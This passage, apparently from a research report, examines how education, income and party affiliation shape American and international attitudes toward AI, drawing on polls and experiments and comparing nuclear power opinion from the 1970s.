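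The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) likewise concluded that Americans' feelings about AI and their engagement with it matter more than their demographics. That may be an accurate description, but it doesn't show whether engagement changes people's feelings or their feelings lead them to engage.

### The knowledge-deficit model

According to the knowledge-deficit model, people oppose a technology because they don't understand it. If this is right, less educated people distrust AI because they know less about it, and teaching them would bring their views closer to those of graduates. The model appeals to scientists and companies because it treats opposition as a mistake that better information can correct.

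One objection is that public knowledge of AI has grown without making people more comfortable. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026, and concern rose too, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Gallup found that 70% of adults now consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024, but negative views have also increased. In Switzerland, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found lower acceptance of AI after ChatGPT's launch than before it. These trends do not refute the model, because AI itself changed a great deal in those years. People may have had good reasons to become more worried, and might have worried even more if they had known less.

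Another objection is that knowing more about AI can mean knowing more about its problems. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood more about AI ethics found particular uses of AI less acceptable. For personal uses, general skill with AI had no clear relationship with acceptance, although skilled people were more confident in their judgments. Courses on writing prompts and on biased algorithms would both increase AI literacy, but they might move opinion in opposite directions.

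People can also understand a technology well and still oppose it because of their values or interests. A call-center worker may want chatbots restricted because she knows exactly what they can do.

The model is hard to test with polls because they usually ask people to rate their own knowledge. According to *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), these ratings are often weakly related or unrelated to test scores. This could distort comparisons by education if, for instance, graduates are more aware of how much they don't know, or more embarrassed to admit it.

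Tully and colleagues reported in 2025 that, across seven studies, people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI. This is nearly the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. They suggested that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works.

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed one of the seven studies, in which 401 people took a 17-question test and reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Low scorers used AI more overall, but mainly because more of them had tried less common tools, such as image generators and AI health apps. The odds of having used such a tool fell by about a third for each increase of one standard deviation in test score. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the relationship was weak and statistically significant only with some sets of controls.

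Careless answers could produce the same pattern. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where low-quality responses are common. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and also report using tools that most people have never tried. This would distort the results most for rare tools, which is where Inouzhe Valdes found the pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence that ignorance makes people like AI, and it does not support the claim that ignorance makes them oppose it.

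### What happens when people use AI?

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from people's decision to use it, because researchers assign access at random. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT for three work tasks made both graduates and non-graduates more positive about AI. The effect looked somewhat larger among graduates, but the difference could be due to chance.

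Before the tasks could affect their views, the two education groups had similar expectations of AI. All participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so this similarity fits the idea that the education gap is partly a gap between people who have sought out AI and people who haven't. But the study had only about 210 non-graduates, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much differences in use could contribute to the education gap. People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely than the control group to see AI as a positive force for themselves and in general. If trying it had the same 8-point effect on Americans, the 17-point education gap in ever having used AI would make a difference of about 1.4 points in these views (0.17 × 8). In YouGov's spring poll, graduates were 15 points more likely than non-graduates to expect positive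 effects on their own lives. The effect of use could be larger than 1.4 points, since a year of regular use may change views more than a half-hour session, but this estimate is far lower than a simple comparison of users and non-users would suggest.

A smaller experiment found that talking to a chatbot mostly changed people's attitudes toward that chatbot. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience with chatbots. Those who talked to the chatbot became less afraid of it and more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in medicine, but they remained as afraid of more abstract or speculative uses and were no more hopeful about AI's potential for society.

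In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers gave people one of four AI tools to use in online discussions and measured their attitudes before and after. For one of these attitudes, none of the tools made a significant difference, and less educated participants did not change significantly more or less than others.

Panel studies follow the same people for longer but cannot assign use at random. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* covers 5,899 Danes surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. In 2022, 37% were unsure whether AI in health care would bring more benefits or more risks. By 2024, 20% had used or tried ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI*, an article about the study, people who used ChatGPT were less likely to be unsure in 2024, and users who had been undecided were more likely to come to see mainly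 benefits. People with less education were less likely to make that change and more likely to become unsure. The participants' average age was 65 and about half had diabetes, so they may have thought about health care more than most people.

People's feelings about AI may also weaken over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes faded. If this happens more widely, heavy users could have weaker attitudes toward AI than people who have just started using it.

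### What happens when people learn about AI?

Information can change opinion in either direction, depending on what people learn. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three experiments in which reading about risks reduced Chinese internet users' acceptance of generative AI. Acceptance fell most when they read about the possible loss of personal property and least when they read about conflicts between technology and ethics.

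King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an American field experiment by the political scientist Yotam Margalit and a colleague that compared the effects of experience and information. In early 2023, they hired workers on Mechanical Turk, and about 1,500 completed the study. Either an algorithm or a human manager gave each worker a well-paid or a badly paid assignment. Each worker then rated eight expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Several days later, the workers answered an apparently unrelated survey on whether governments should use algorithms to make decisions.

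Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and less diligent but did not change their views on government use of AI, even when it had turned them down for the better job. Reading comments about AI did change their views. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read mostly positive comments were 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read mostly negative ones were 8 points less likely. Skeptics became more favorable after reading positive comments, so people did not simply accept whatever suited their existing opinion. The comments had little effect on views about using AI in decisions about punishment, such as parole.

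The effect of the negative comments was also larger than the difference in opinion between more and less educated workers. Giving non-graduates more information about AI could therefore narrow or widen the education gap, depending on whether they hear mainly about AI's benefits or its risks.

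## Does education widen the party divide over AI?

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans and more eager to regulate it. This party difference accounts for very little of the education gap, because graduates are only slightly more Democratic than other adults. The party gap could also be wider among people who went to college than among those who didn't, but the main pollsters do not publish the figures needed to check this.

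### The party gap in 2026

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. Concern among Democrats had risen steadily from 31% in 2021.

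Polls from 2026 show Democrats well ahead of Republicans on several other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has the most recent figures on how serious people think the risks are.

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | +29 |
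| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |

These questions differ from Pew's, so the table cannot show how much the gap has grown since 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives better evidence of a change because it compares answers over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The divide between liberals and conservatives overlaps heavily, though not completely, with the divide between Democrats and Republicans.

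The party gap is largest on questions about the government. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, and employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about their own jobs (24% and 26%). Some of the 29-point gap on regulation exists because more Republicans than Democrats gave no opinion (18% and 6%). Among those with an opinion, 94% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little.

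Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, worker protection, and innovation. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking at a time when Americans are divided on almost everything else.

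In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, published in the Cobb County Courier, a group of pollsters reported that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. Party made no significant difference after they adjusted for ideology, education, income and other characteristics. Adjusting for ideology probably removed much of the 12-point gap, since most Democrats are liberal or moderate and most Republicans are conservative.

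### How much of the education gap comes from party?

Differences in party between graduates and other adults can create an education gap in attitudes toward AI, just as differences in age or sex can. The size of the effect depends on how much more Democratic the graduates are.

Quinnipiac's tables do not show the party mix of each education group, but AIPI's June poll of likely voters does. Graduates were 38% Democratic and 32% Republican, and non-graduates were 34% Democratic and 36% Republican. The share who belonged to neither party was the same. For the belief that the government is doing too little to regulate AI, multiplying each party's 4-point difference by the percentage of its supporters who hold that belief gives an expected education gap of

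0.04 × 88 − 0.04 × 59 = 1.2 points.

The actual education gap was 9 points, so party explains roughly an eighth of it. AIPI's likely voters may differ in party mix from Quinnipiac's adults, but even if graduates were 12 points more Democratic and 12 points less Republican than non-graduates, party would explain only 3.5 of the 9 points. Both differences would have to be 31 points for party to explain the whole gap.

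The table repeats the calculation for other questions in Quinnipiac's March poll.

| Answer, March 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Actual education gap (points) | Gap expected from party mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | +9 | +1.2 |
| AI's developers do not represent my interests | 54% | 35% | +11 | +0.8 |
| Businesses are not transparent enough about AI | 84% | 67% | +7 | +0.7 |
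| Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | +1 | +0.8 |
| More harm than good in daily life | 59% | 52% | −7 | +0.3 |
| More harm than good in health care | 52% | 42% | −8 | +0.4 |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 31% | 38% | +12 | −0.3 |

Party mix doesn't explain the education gaps in the last three rows. Democrats are less hopeful than Republicans about daily life and health care, yet graduates, who lean slightly Democratic, are more hopeful than non-graduates. If both education groups had the same party mix, these gaps would be a little larger.

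The same thing happens with international competition. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Graduates are less likely than non-graduates to be Republican, but more of them thought so (50% versus 39%). The gap between graduates and non-graduates within the parties must therefore average at least 11 points.

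### Is the party gap larger among graduates?

Two groups can have almost the same party mix and still be divided by party to very different degrees. The difference is an interaction between education and party:

interaction = (*D* − *R* among graduates) − (*D* − *R* among non-graduates),

where *D* and *R* are the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give an answer. If the result is positive, Democrats and Republicans with degrees disagree more than those without.

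Quinnipiac, AIPI and Pew report results by party and by education separately, so readers can't tell from them whether education widens the party divide. The table shows three hypothetical populations. In each, the shares of Democrats, Republicans, graduates and non-graduates who think the government does too little to regulate AI are within about one percentage point of Quinnipiac's published figures.

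| Imaginary public | Democratic graduates | Republican graduates | Party gap, graduates | Democratic non-graduates | Republican non-graduates | Party gap, non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education makes no difference to the party gap | 93% | 64% | 29 | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| Education widens it | 97% | 59% | 38 | 81% | 59% | 22 |
| Education narrows it | 88% | 69% | 19 | 88% | 53% | 35 |

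(The figures assume that graduates are 40% of adults, that the party mix is AIPI's, and that the education gap among independents is 8 points.)

Advocates of regulation would need a different campaign for each of the three publics. In the second, a degree has no effect on Republicans, so Republican graduates would be as hard to persuade as other Republicans. In the third, Republican graduates are much closer to Democrats, so the people who most need persuading are Republicans without a degree.

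The pollsters could publish the missing columns, but in most polls the groups would be too small to measure the interaction reliably. AIPI interviewed about 120 Democratic and 100 Republican graduates. With the poll's design effect of 1.85, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 20 points, so even the second public, where the interaction is 16 points, might look the same as the first. A poll of the same design would need about 8,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points.

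Pew's samples are closer to the size needed to test whether education widens the party divide. Gottfried and colleagues' February sample had 2,618 Democrats and 2,297 Republicans, counting independents who lean toward a party. If 40% of each were graduates, the margin of error on the difference between the two parties' education gaps would be about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a large effect. Pew already asks about confidence in AI regulation and about AI's effect on society.

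### Why education might divide the parties

An elite cue is a signal from a party, politician or other leader that people use to form an opinion. Few voters have time to study AI policy, so when President Trump opposes a rule, a Republican may oppose it, and a Democrat may support it, for that reason alone. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that on polarized issues people tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on the arguments.

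In the political scientist John Zaller's account of this process, people who follow politics closely receive more signals from the parties and are better at recognizing and rejecting those from the other side. Graduates tend to follow politics more closely, so graduates in opposing parties may end up further apart than non-graduates.

Suppose the two parties campaign on opposite sides of an AI bill. An attentive voter has an 80% chance of hearing their own party's message and a 60% chance of hearing the other party's. Attentive voters accept their own party's message 50% of the time when they hear it, and the other party's 5% of the time. On balance, about 37% of them move toward their party's position (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.05). An inattentive voter has only a 30% chance of hearing their own party's message and a 20% chance of hearing the other's. Inattentive voters also accept their own party's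 message 50% of the time, but they are less likely to notice who is speaking, so they accept the other party's 30% of the time. On balance, 9% of them move toward their party's position (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3). The campaign would therefore open a party gap about four times as large among attentive voters as among inattentive ones.

The theory predicts that education will widen the party divide over AI only once the parties have taken clear and opposing positions. If leaders of both parties supported the bill, attentive voters in both parties would hear of this first and move in the same direction. If one party's leaders disagreed with each other, its attentive supporters would hear both sides from people they trust.

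Even if the party gap were larger among graduates, cues might not be the cause. Graduates may read more partisan news, have more consistent political values, or be better at finding arguments for what they already believe.

### What are the parties telling voters?

When AI first became a major public issue, the parties had not taken clear sides. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and again in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Officials from the two parties agreed more about AI's likely effects than about what to do. A voter who took cues from local officials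 in 2023 would have found that most officials in both parties favored regulation.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and identifies four triggers that could make such an issue partisan. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

President Trump has since given Republicans a clear signal. He has said the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", according to Pew Research Center. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an opinion essay critical of the order, argues that it clarified where each political faction stands. Swartz's *Voters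 Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have all argued that regulation could cause the country to lose its lead in AI.

Other Republicans have been less united. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to pass a measure blocking state AI laws before Trump issued his order. The proposals for a federal law that followed, including one from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, differed significantly, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), which published Toscano and Stone's report. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but were still skeptical of letting the industry develop it without government safeguards. Dean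 Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were mostly unconvinced that having no regulation was best.

Many Republicans have not followed the president on AI. In the fall of 2026, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly and 61% wanted more regulation. Swartz also found that most registered voters overall preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

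Democrats' signals are harder to summarize. POLITICO reports that they oppose Trump's plan for a federal AI framework, but their supporters can't tell from that what to favor instead. People are also less likely to take cues from a party they don't trust on an issue, and neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the poll that Labow described, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Based on the shares of Democrats and Republicans in Pew's February survey, fewer than half of each party's supporters would prefer their own party on AI, even if everyone who chose a party was one of its supporters.

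### Do people follow party cues on AI?

Party cues could explain some shifts in opinion. In Pew Research Center's surveys before and after the change of president, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured opinion daily, found that Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did from December 2024. Its author suggests that people may support powerful technologies more when their party is in power.

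This explanation differs slightly from elite cues. A Democrat may lose confidence in AI regulation because Democratic leaders criticize Trump, which is a cue from her own party, but she may also lose it without any cue because she does not trust Trump to regulate anything.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans about four kinds of AI moderation, including measures to improve safety and reduce bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats favored all four more than supporters of other parties did, which matches what those parties' leaders say. But people may have chosen these parties because they already held such views.

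AIPI's June poll offers a more direct hint, because its questions attributed similar policies to different people.

| What the question described | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap (points) | Education gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that the federal government is already working on with companies | 56% | 65% | −9 | +9 |
| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | −2 | +5 |
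| A formal safety review like the one for new drugs, suggested by unnamed officials | 76% | 64% | +12 | +7 |
| A focus on safety review, when some executive-branch leaders prefer helping companies | 74% | 62% | +12 | +10 |

Republicans' support hardly changed when the policy appeared to come from the current administration, but Democrats' support was up to 20 points lower. Democrats seem to have been reacting against a source they oppose. Graduates were 5 to 10 points more supportive than non-graduates regardless of which party was more supportive, which is further evidence that party differences don't explain the education gap.

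The comparison is not an experiment, because everyone answered all four questions in the same order. The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents expressed support or opposition in the first two and chose between two approaches in the last two. The first question also included the argument that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies, which may worry Democrats more when Trump is president.

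In experiments on party cues, researchers usually tell only some participants where a party stands. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news stories barely changed most people's policy views, although earlier experiments with invented material had often found strong effects. Real stories contain much more than a party's position, so a voter who reads that Trump opposes an AI rule will usually also read something about the rule.

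Three experiments involve both AI and politics, but none gives participants a leader's position on an AI policy. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT over three rounds. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive and led them to push back more. Party signals can therefore affect how much people trust an AI tool, but the experiment does not show that such signals would change what people want the government to do.

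*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer. Participants read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, and the survey asked whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation and whether to halt the development of powerful AI. The study tested whether people discount bad behavior by their own side, and the parties' views on regulation played no part in it. In one group of 1,477 participants, who on average liked the Republican Party much more than the Democratic Party, 41% supported an immediate halt.

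The third, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. It had participants reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. The results could show whether thinking about class changes people's priorities, but the study does not test party cues.

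Researchers could test this directly by describing one AI policy, such as mandatory safety tests, and randomly telling participants that Trump opposes it, that a Republican senator supports it, that Democratic leaders support it, or nothing about anyone's position. If Zaller's account applies to AI, the cues should change support more among graduates than among non-graduates. They should also change it more among people who follow politics closely than among people who don't, which would be a better test. The experiment would have to be large. If Trump's opposition lowered support by 15 points among Republican graduates and 5 points among other Republicans, researchers would need about 3,000 Republicans, half of them graduates, for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference in this comparison alone.

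## Do the same divides appear outside the United States?

Some do. In most countries that pollsters have compared, people with more education have heard more about AI, and richer people expect more benefit from it. Job fears and support for regulation do not follow class as consistently. In Britain, for example, graduates are clearly more worried than other workers about losing their own jobs, but in the United States they are not.

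### Britain

The most detailed British evidence comes from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), which reports four April surveys. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. King's names no outside funder.

The public sample included 1,215 workers, whom King's divided by education. It counted anyone with a higher education qualification, including certificates that take about a year, as a graduate. This definition is broader than the American category of people with a four-year degree. About 62% of the workers were graduates by this definition.

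| Answer, April 2026 | Graduate workers | Non-graduate workers | Education gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried about AI replacing own job | 19% | 14% | +5 |
| Very or somewhat worried about it | 45% | 34% | +11 |
| Not at all worried about it | 17% | 31% | −14 |
| Likely to need to retrain for another career because of AI | 36% | 24% | +12 |
| AI can do at least some of my work as well as I can | 49% | 33% | +16 |
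| Excited about AI making own job easier or more interesting | 41% | 28% | +13 |

If the design effect is about 1.5, chance could produce a gap of up to 7 points when percentages are near 50. Only the gap in strong worry is small enough that it could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, by contrast, American graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to be concerned about their own jobs, and non-graduates were more likely to be very concerned.

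British graduates' worries match their view of what AI can do, as they were more likely than non-graduates to say that it could already do some of their work. The public also thinks office jobs are in danger. When King's College London asked which workers were most at risk, 38% chose junior staff in professional roles, 22% routine manual workers, and 5% skilled manual workers such as plumbers.

Age may explain some of the education gap. Among workers aged 16 to 29, 44% thought they would probably need to retrain, compared with 16% of those aged 45 to 64. If the share of graduates in the younger group were 10 percentage points higher than the share of other workers, and the share in the older group were 10 points lower, age alone would produce about 3 points of the 12-point gap on retraining (0.1 × 28).

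In the King's survey in Britain, 69% of the public were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. The share was about the same across education levels, and worry about jobs in general hardly varies with education in the United States either.

British pollsters often measure class by social grade, which depends on the occupation of the household's chief income earner. Grade A covers senior managers and top professionals, B middle managers and other professionals, and C1 clerical and junior managerial staff. C2 covers skilled manual workers, D semi-skilled and unskilled manual workers, and E casual workers and people who live on the state pension or benefits. Pollsters usually combine the grades into two groups, and treat ABC1 as middle class and C2DE as working class. Like the American blue-collar label, C2DE therefore includes some prosperous tradespeople.

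King's does not report results by social grade or income, so its surveys cannot show whether C2DE households see AI differently. The closest substitute is to compare the public with the employers, who were all senior managers or directors. King's asked both groups whether AI companies should be closely regulated, even if that slows development, or be free to develop AI as fast as possible.

| Group | Close regulation | Free to develop | Don't know | Close regulation, among those with an opinion |
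|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 66% | 13% | 21% | 84% |
| Workers | 65% | 16% | 19% | 80% |
| University students | 63% | 27% | 10% | 70% |
| Employers | 66% | 29% | 5% | 69% |

Employers were as likely as the public to want close regulation, but more than twice as likely to oppose it. They differed more sharply from workers over taxes, with 43% of employers and 24% of workers saying companies should be free to replace workers with AI without paying extra tax. Employers would have to pay such a tax, so the gap may reflect their interests as business owners and managers more than their class.

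### Awareness and optimism

Three large international surveys compare people by education or income. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's results from 25 countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The third is the annual Trust Barometer from the public relations firm Edelman (2026).

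| Survey | Who paid | How it reached people | Measure of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | Mainly the Pew Charitable Trusts | Mostly by phone or face to face | Education |
| Gillespie and colleagues | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Online panels | University education, and income on a ladder from 1 to 10 |
| Edelman | Edelman | Online interviews | Income compared with others in the same country |

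The education gap in awareness is the most widespread. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the 25 countries they surveyed, more educated people were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In about half of the countries, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned about it. This resembles the American pattern, in which non-graduates see fewer benefits to weigh against the harms.

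The size of these gaps is hard to compare between countries. In rich countries, Pew counted people as more educated if they had studied beyond secondary school, while in middle-income countries, finishing upper secondary school was enough. In several countries, less educated people were also less likely to answer. About 26% of Indians gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement, compared with 2% of Americans.

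Income divides people more than education does in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, as it did in some of Quinnipiac's results. Their report combines all 47 countries:

| Answer | No university education | University education | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 52% | 32% | 45% | 69% |
| Uses AI at least every few months | 57% | 74% | 47% | 66% | 88% |
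| Has had some AI training | 27% | 50% | 18% | 38% | 70% |

The low- and high-income groups were only 15% and 13% of the sample, but high-income people were still about 26 points more trusting than the rest of the sample.

Differences between countries explain only part of the income and education gaps in trust. In emerging economies such as India and Brazil, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Even if every high-income respondent lived in an emerging economy and every low-income respondent in an advanced one, this 18-point difference would account for only about half of the 37-point income gap. For education, the country samples allow a better estimate. On average, 59% of respondents in emerging economies and 47% in advanced ones had been to university, which would account for about 2 points of the 13-point gap.

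The income measure is also subjective, because respondents placed their own household on the ladder. Someone who tends to pick high numbers on any scale would seem both rich and trusting. This tendency probably isn't the main reason income and trust are linked, because people with high incomes were less likely than others to agree that AI needs regulation.

Edelman's 2026 survey also found that 54% of low-income and 44% of middle-income people expected generative AI to leave them behind rather than bring them real advantages. According to ASIS International, the figure for high-income people was 31%. Some of this may reflect a more general pessimism, since Edelman also found that low-income people trust institutions less. This trust gap was widest in the United States, at 29 points.

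Attitudes also vary by occupation, and not always in line with education. In an earlier Edelman survey, described in Fortune (2025), technology workers who embraced AI at work outnumbered those who rejected it by 3.5 to 1, while transport workers rejected it by 2 to 1. Education workers also rejected it, by 1.5 to 1, although many of them are graduates.

### Support for regulation

The international evidence on income and support for AI regulation is contradictory. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54% of high-income people thought AI regulation was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% of people on middle and low incomes. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, support for regulation rose with income.

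One possible reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg compared people within the same country, while the Melbourne figures pool all countries. In the Melbourne survey, the average rating for the adequacy of current AI laws was at least 5.2 out of 7 in India, China and Nigeria, compared with 3.6 in Britain and 3.4 in the United States. If India, China and Nigeria supplied many of the high-income respondents, satisfaction with local laws could look like an effect of income. This could help explain why 69% of high-income people, but only 28% of low-income people, thought existing regulation was sufficient.

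The pooled figures do not show whether richer people in any one country want less regulation. In the United States, Quinnipiac found that views on whether the government was doing enough hardly differed by income.

### What online samples miss

Results from poorer countries need particular caution. Two surveys of Indians, done at almost the same time, evidently reached very different people. In the Melbourne survey, 87% of the Indian respondents had a university education, several times the share among Indian adults, and 92% used AI at least every few months. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI.

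Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online respondents in emerging economies tend to be more educated, urban, young and affluent than the general population. The differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But this adjustment can't show what people who are not online think, and Jacobs' survey had the same problem in India.

An online panel that reaches only urban, connected non-graduates can reverse the measured class difference. Suppose 70% of graduates in a poor country expect to benefit from AI. One-fifth of non-graduates live in cities and use the internet, and 75% of this group expect to benefit. Only 35% of other non-graduates do. The true figure for all non-graduates is then 43% (0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 35), 27 points below graduates, but the panel would put them 5 points above. Weighting by education would not correct this.

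Edelman's income groups also have this problem, because Edelman sets them separately for each country using the incomes of its respondents there. If an online sample leaves out the rural poor, its bottom quarter may consist of city dwellers with fairly ordinary incomes.

### Why countries might differ

People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. Where few people know about AI, the main divide may be between those who have an opinion and those who don't. In richer countries, where nearly everyone has heard of AI, education is more likely to affect which opinion people hold.

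Economic growth may also make job losses less frightening. In the Melbourne survey, 39% of employees in emerging economies thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, compared with 23% in advanced economies. They were more optimistic even though more of them said AI could perform key parts of their own job (53%, compared with 35%). People who have seen new industries grow quickly may expect to find other work, although the online samples probably exaggerate this optimism.

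There is only weak evidence for the expectation that welfare provision matters most to people with few savings. In the survey that Fortune described, 71% of the poorest quarter of Britons and 65% of the poorest quarter of Americans expected AI to leave them behind. Britons keep their public health care if they lose their jobs, so if a stronger safety net made people less pessimistic, the British figure should be lower. However, British unemployment benefits are low compared with wages, and people can feel left behind without fearing unemployment.

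The state of the labor market is a better explanation for British graduates' worries. King's College London cites figures from job sites showing that entry-level vacancies fell by 32% between ChatGPT's launch and June 2025, and that adverts for graduate jobs fell by 33% in a year. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's found that hiring had fallen more in British firms and occupations with greater exposure to AI, and that the effects on employment were largest in high-wage industries. In the American data that Dominski and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, the decline among young workers was mainly among those without a degree.

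This could explain why graduates are the more worried group in Britain but not in the United States. The explanation could hold even if AI did not cause the decline, because graduates who see fewer vacancies may blame AI anyway. A British government review concluded that the evidence for AI's role was suggestive but that it was too early to establish the cause.

Political parties may also shape class differences, particularly where they disagree about who should regulate AI. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, more educated people were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI. In Britain, 67% of people with education beyond secondary school and 49% of others trusted it. This gap may reflect views of the EU more than views of AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view.

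Support for populist parties explains less of the British gap. Among people with a favorable view of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, 46% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 63% of those with an unfavorable view. Even if Reform were 25 points more popular among less educated people, this 17-point difference would account for only about 4 points of the 18-point gap (0.25 × 17).

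## Did earlier technologies divide people by class in the same way?

Earlier technologies divided people by class in partly the same way. Graduates and people with high incomes were on average more favorable to nuclear power and automation than other people, much as they now expect more benefit from AI. The evidence of a class divide is much weaker for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. The jobs affected also differ, since robots mostly replaced manual workers, while AI is better at office tasks.

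### Nuclear power

From 1975 to 1980, the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether they favored or opposed building more nuclear power plants. *Nuclear power and the public* (Rankin et al., 1981) averages the answers for each level of education. The last column of the table leaves out people who were unsure.

| Education | Favor | Oppose | Unsure | Favor, among those with an opinion |
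|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | 42% | 30% | 28% | 58% |
| High-school graduate | 47% | 35% | 18% | 57% |
| Some college | 52% | 34% | 14% | 61% |
| College graduate | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |
| Graduate school | 57% | 32% | 11% | 64% |

Support was 15 points higher among people who had been to graduate school than among those who had only been to grade school, but opposition hardly varied. The gap was mostly due to less educated people being unsure more often, as they are in many AI polls.

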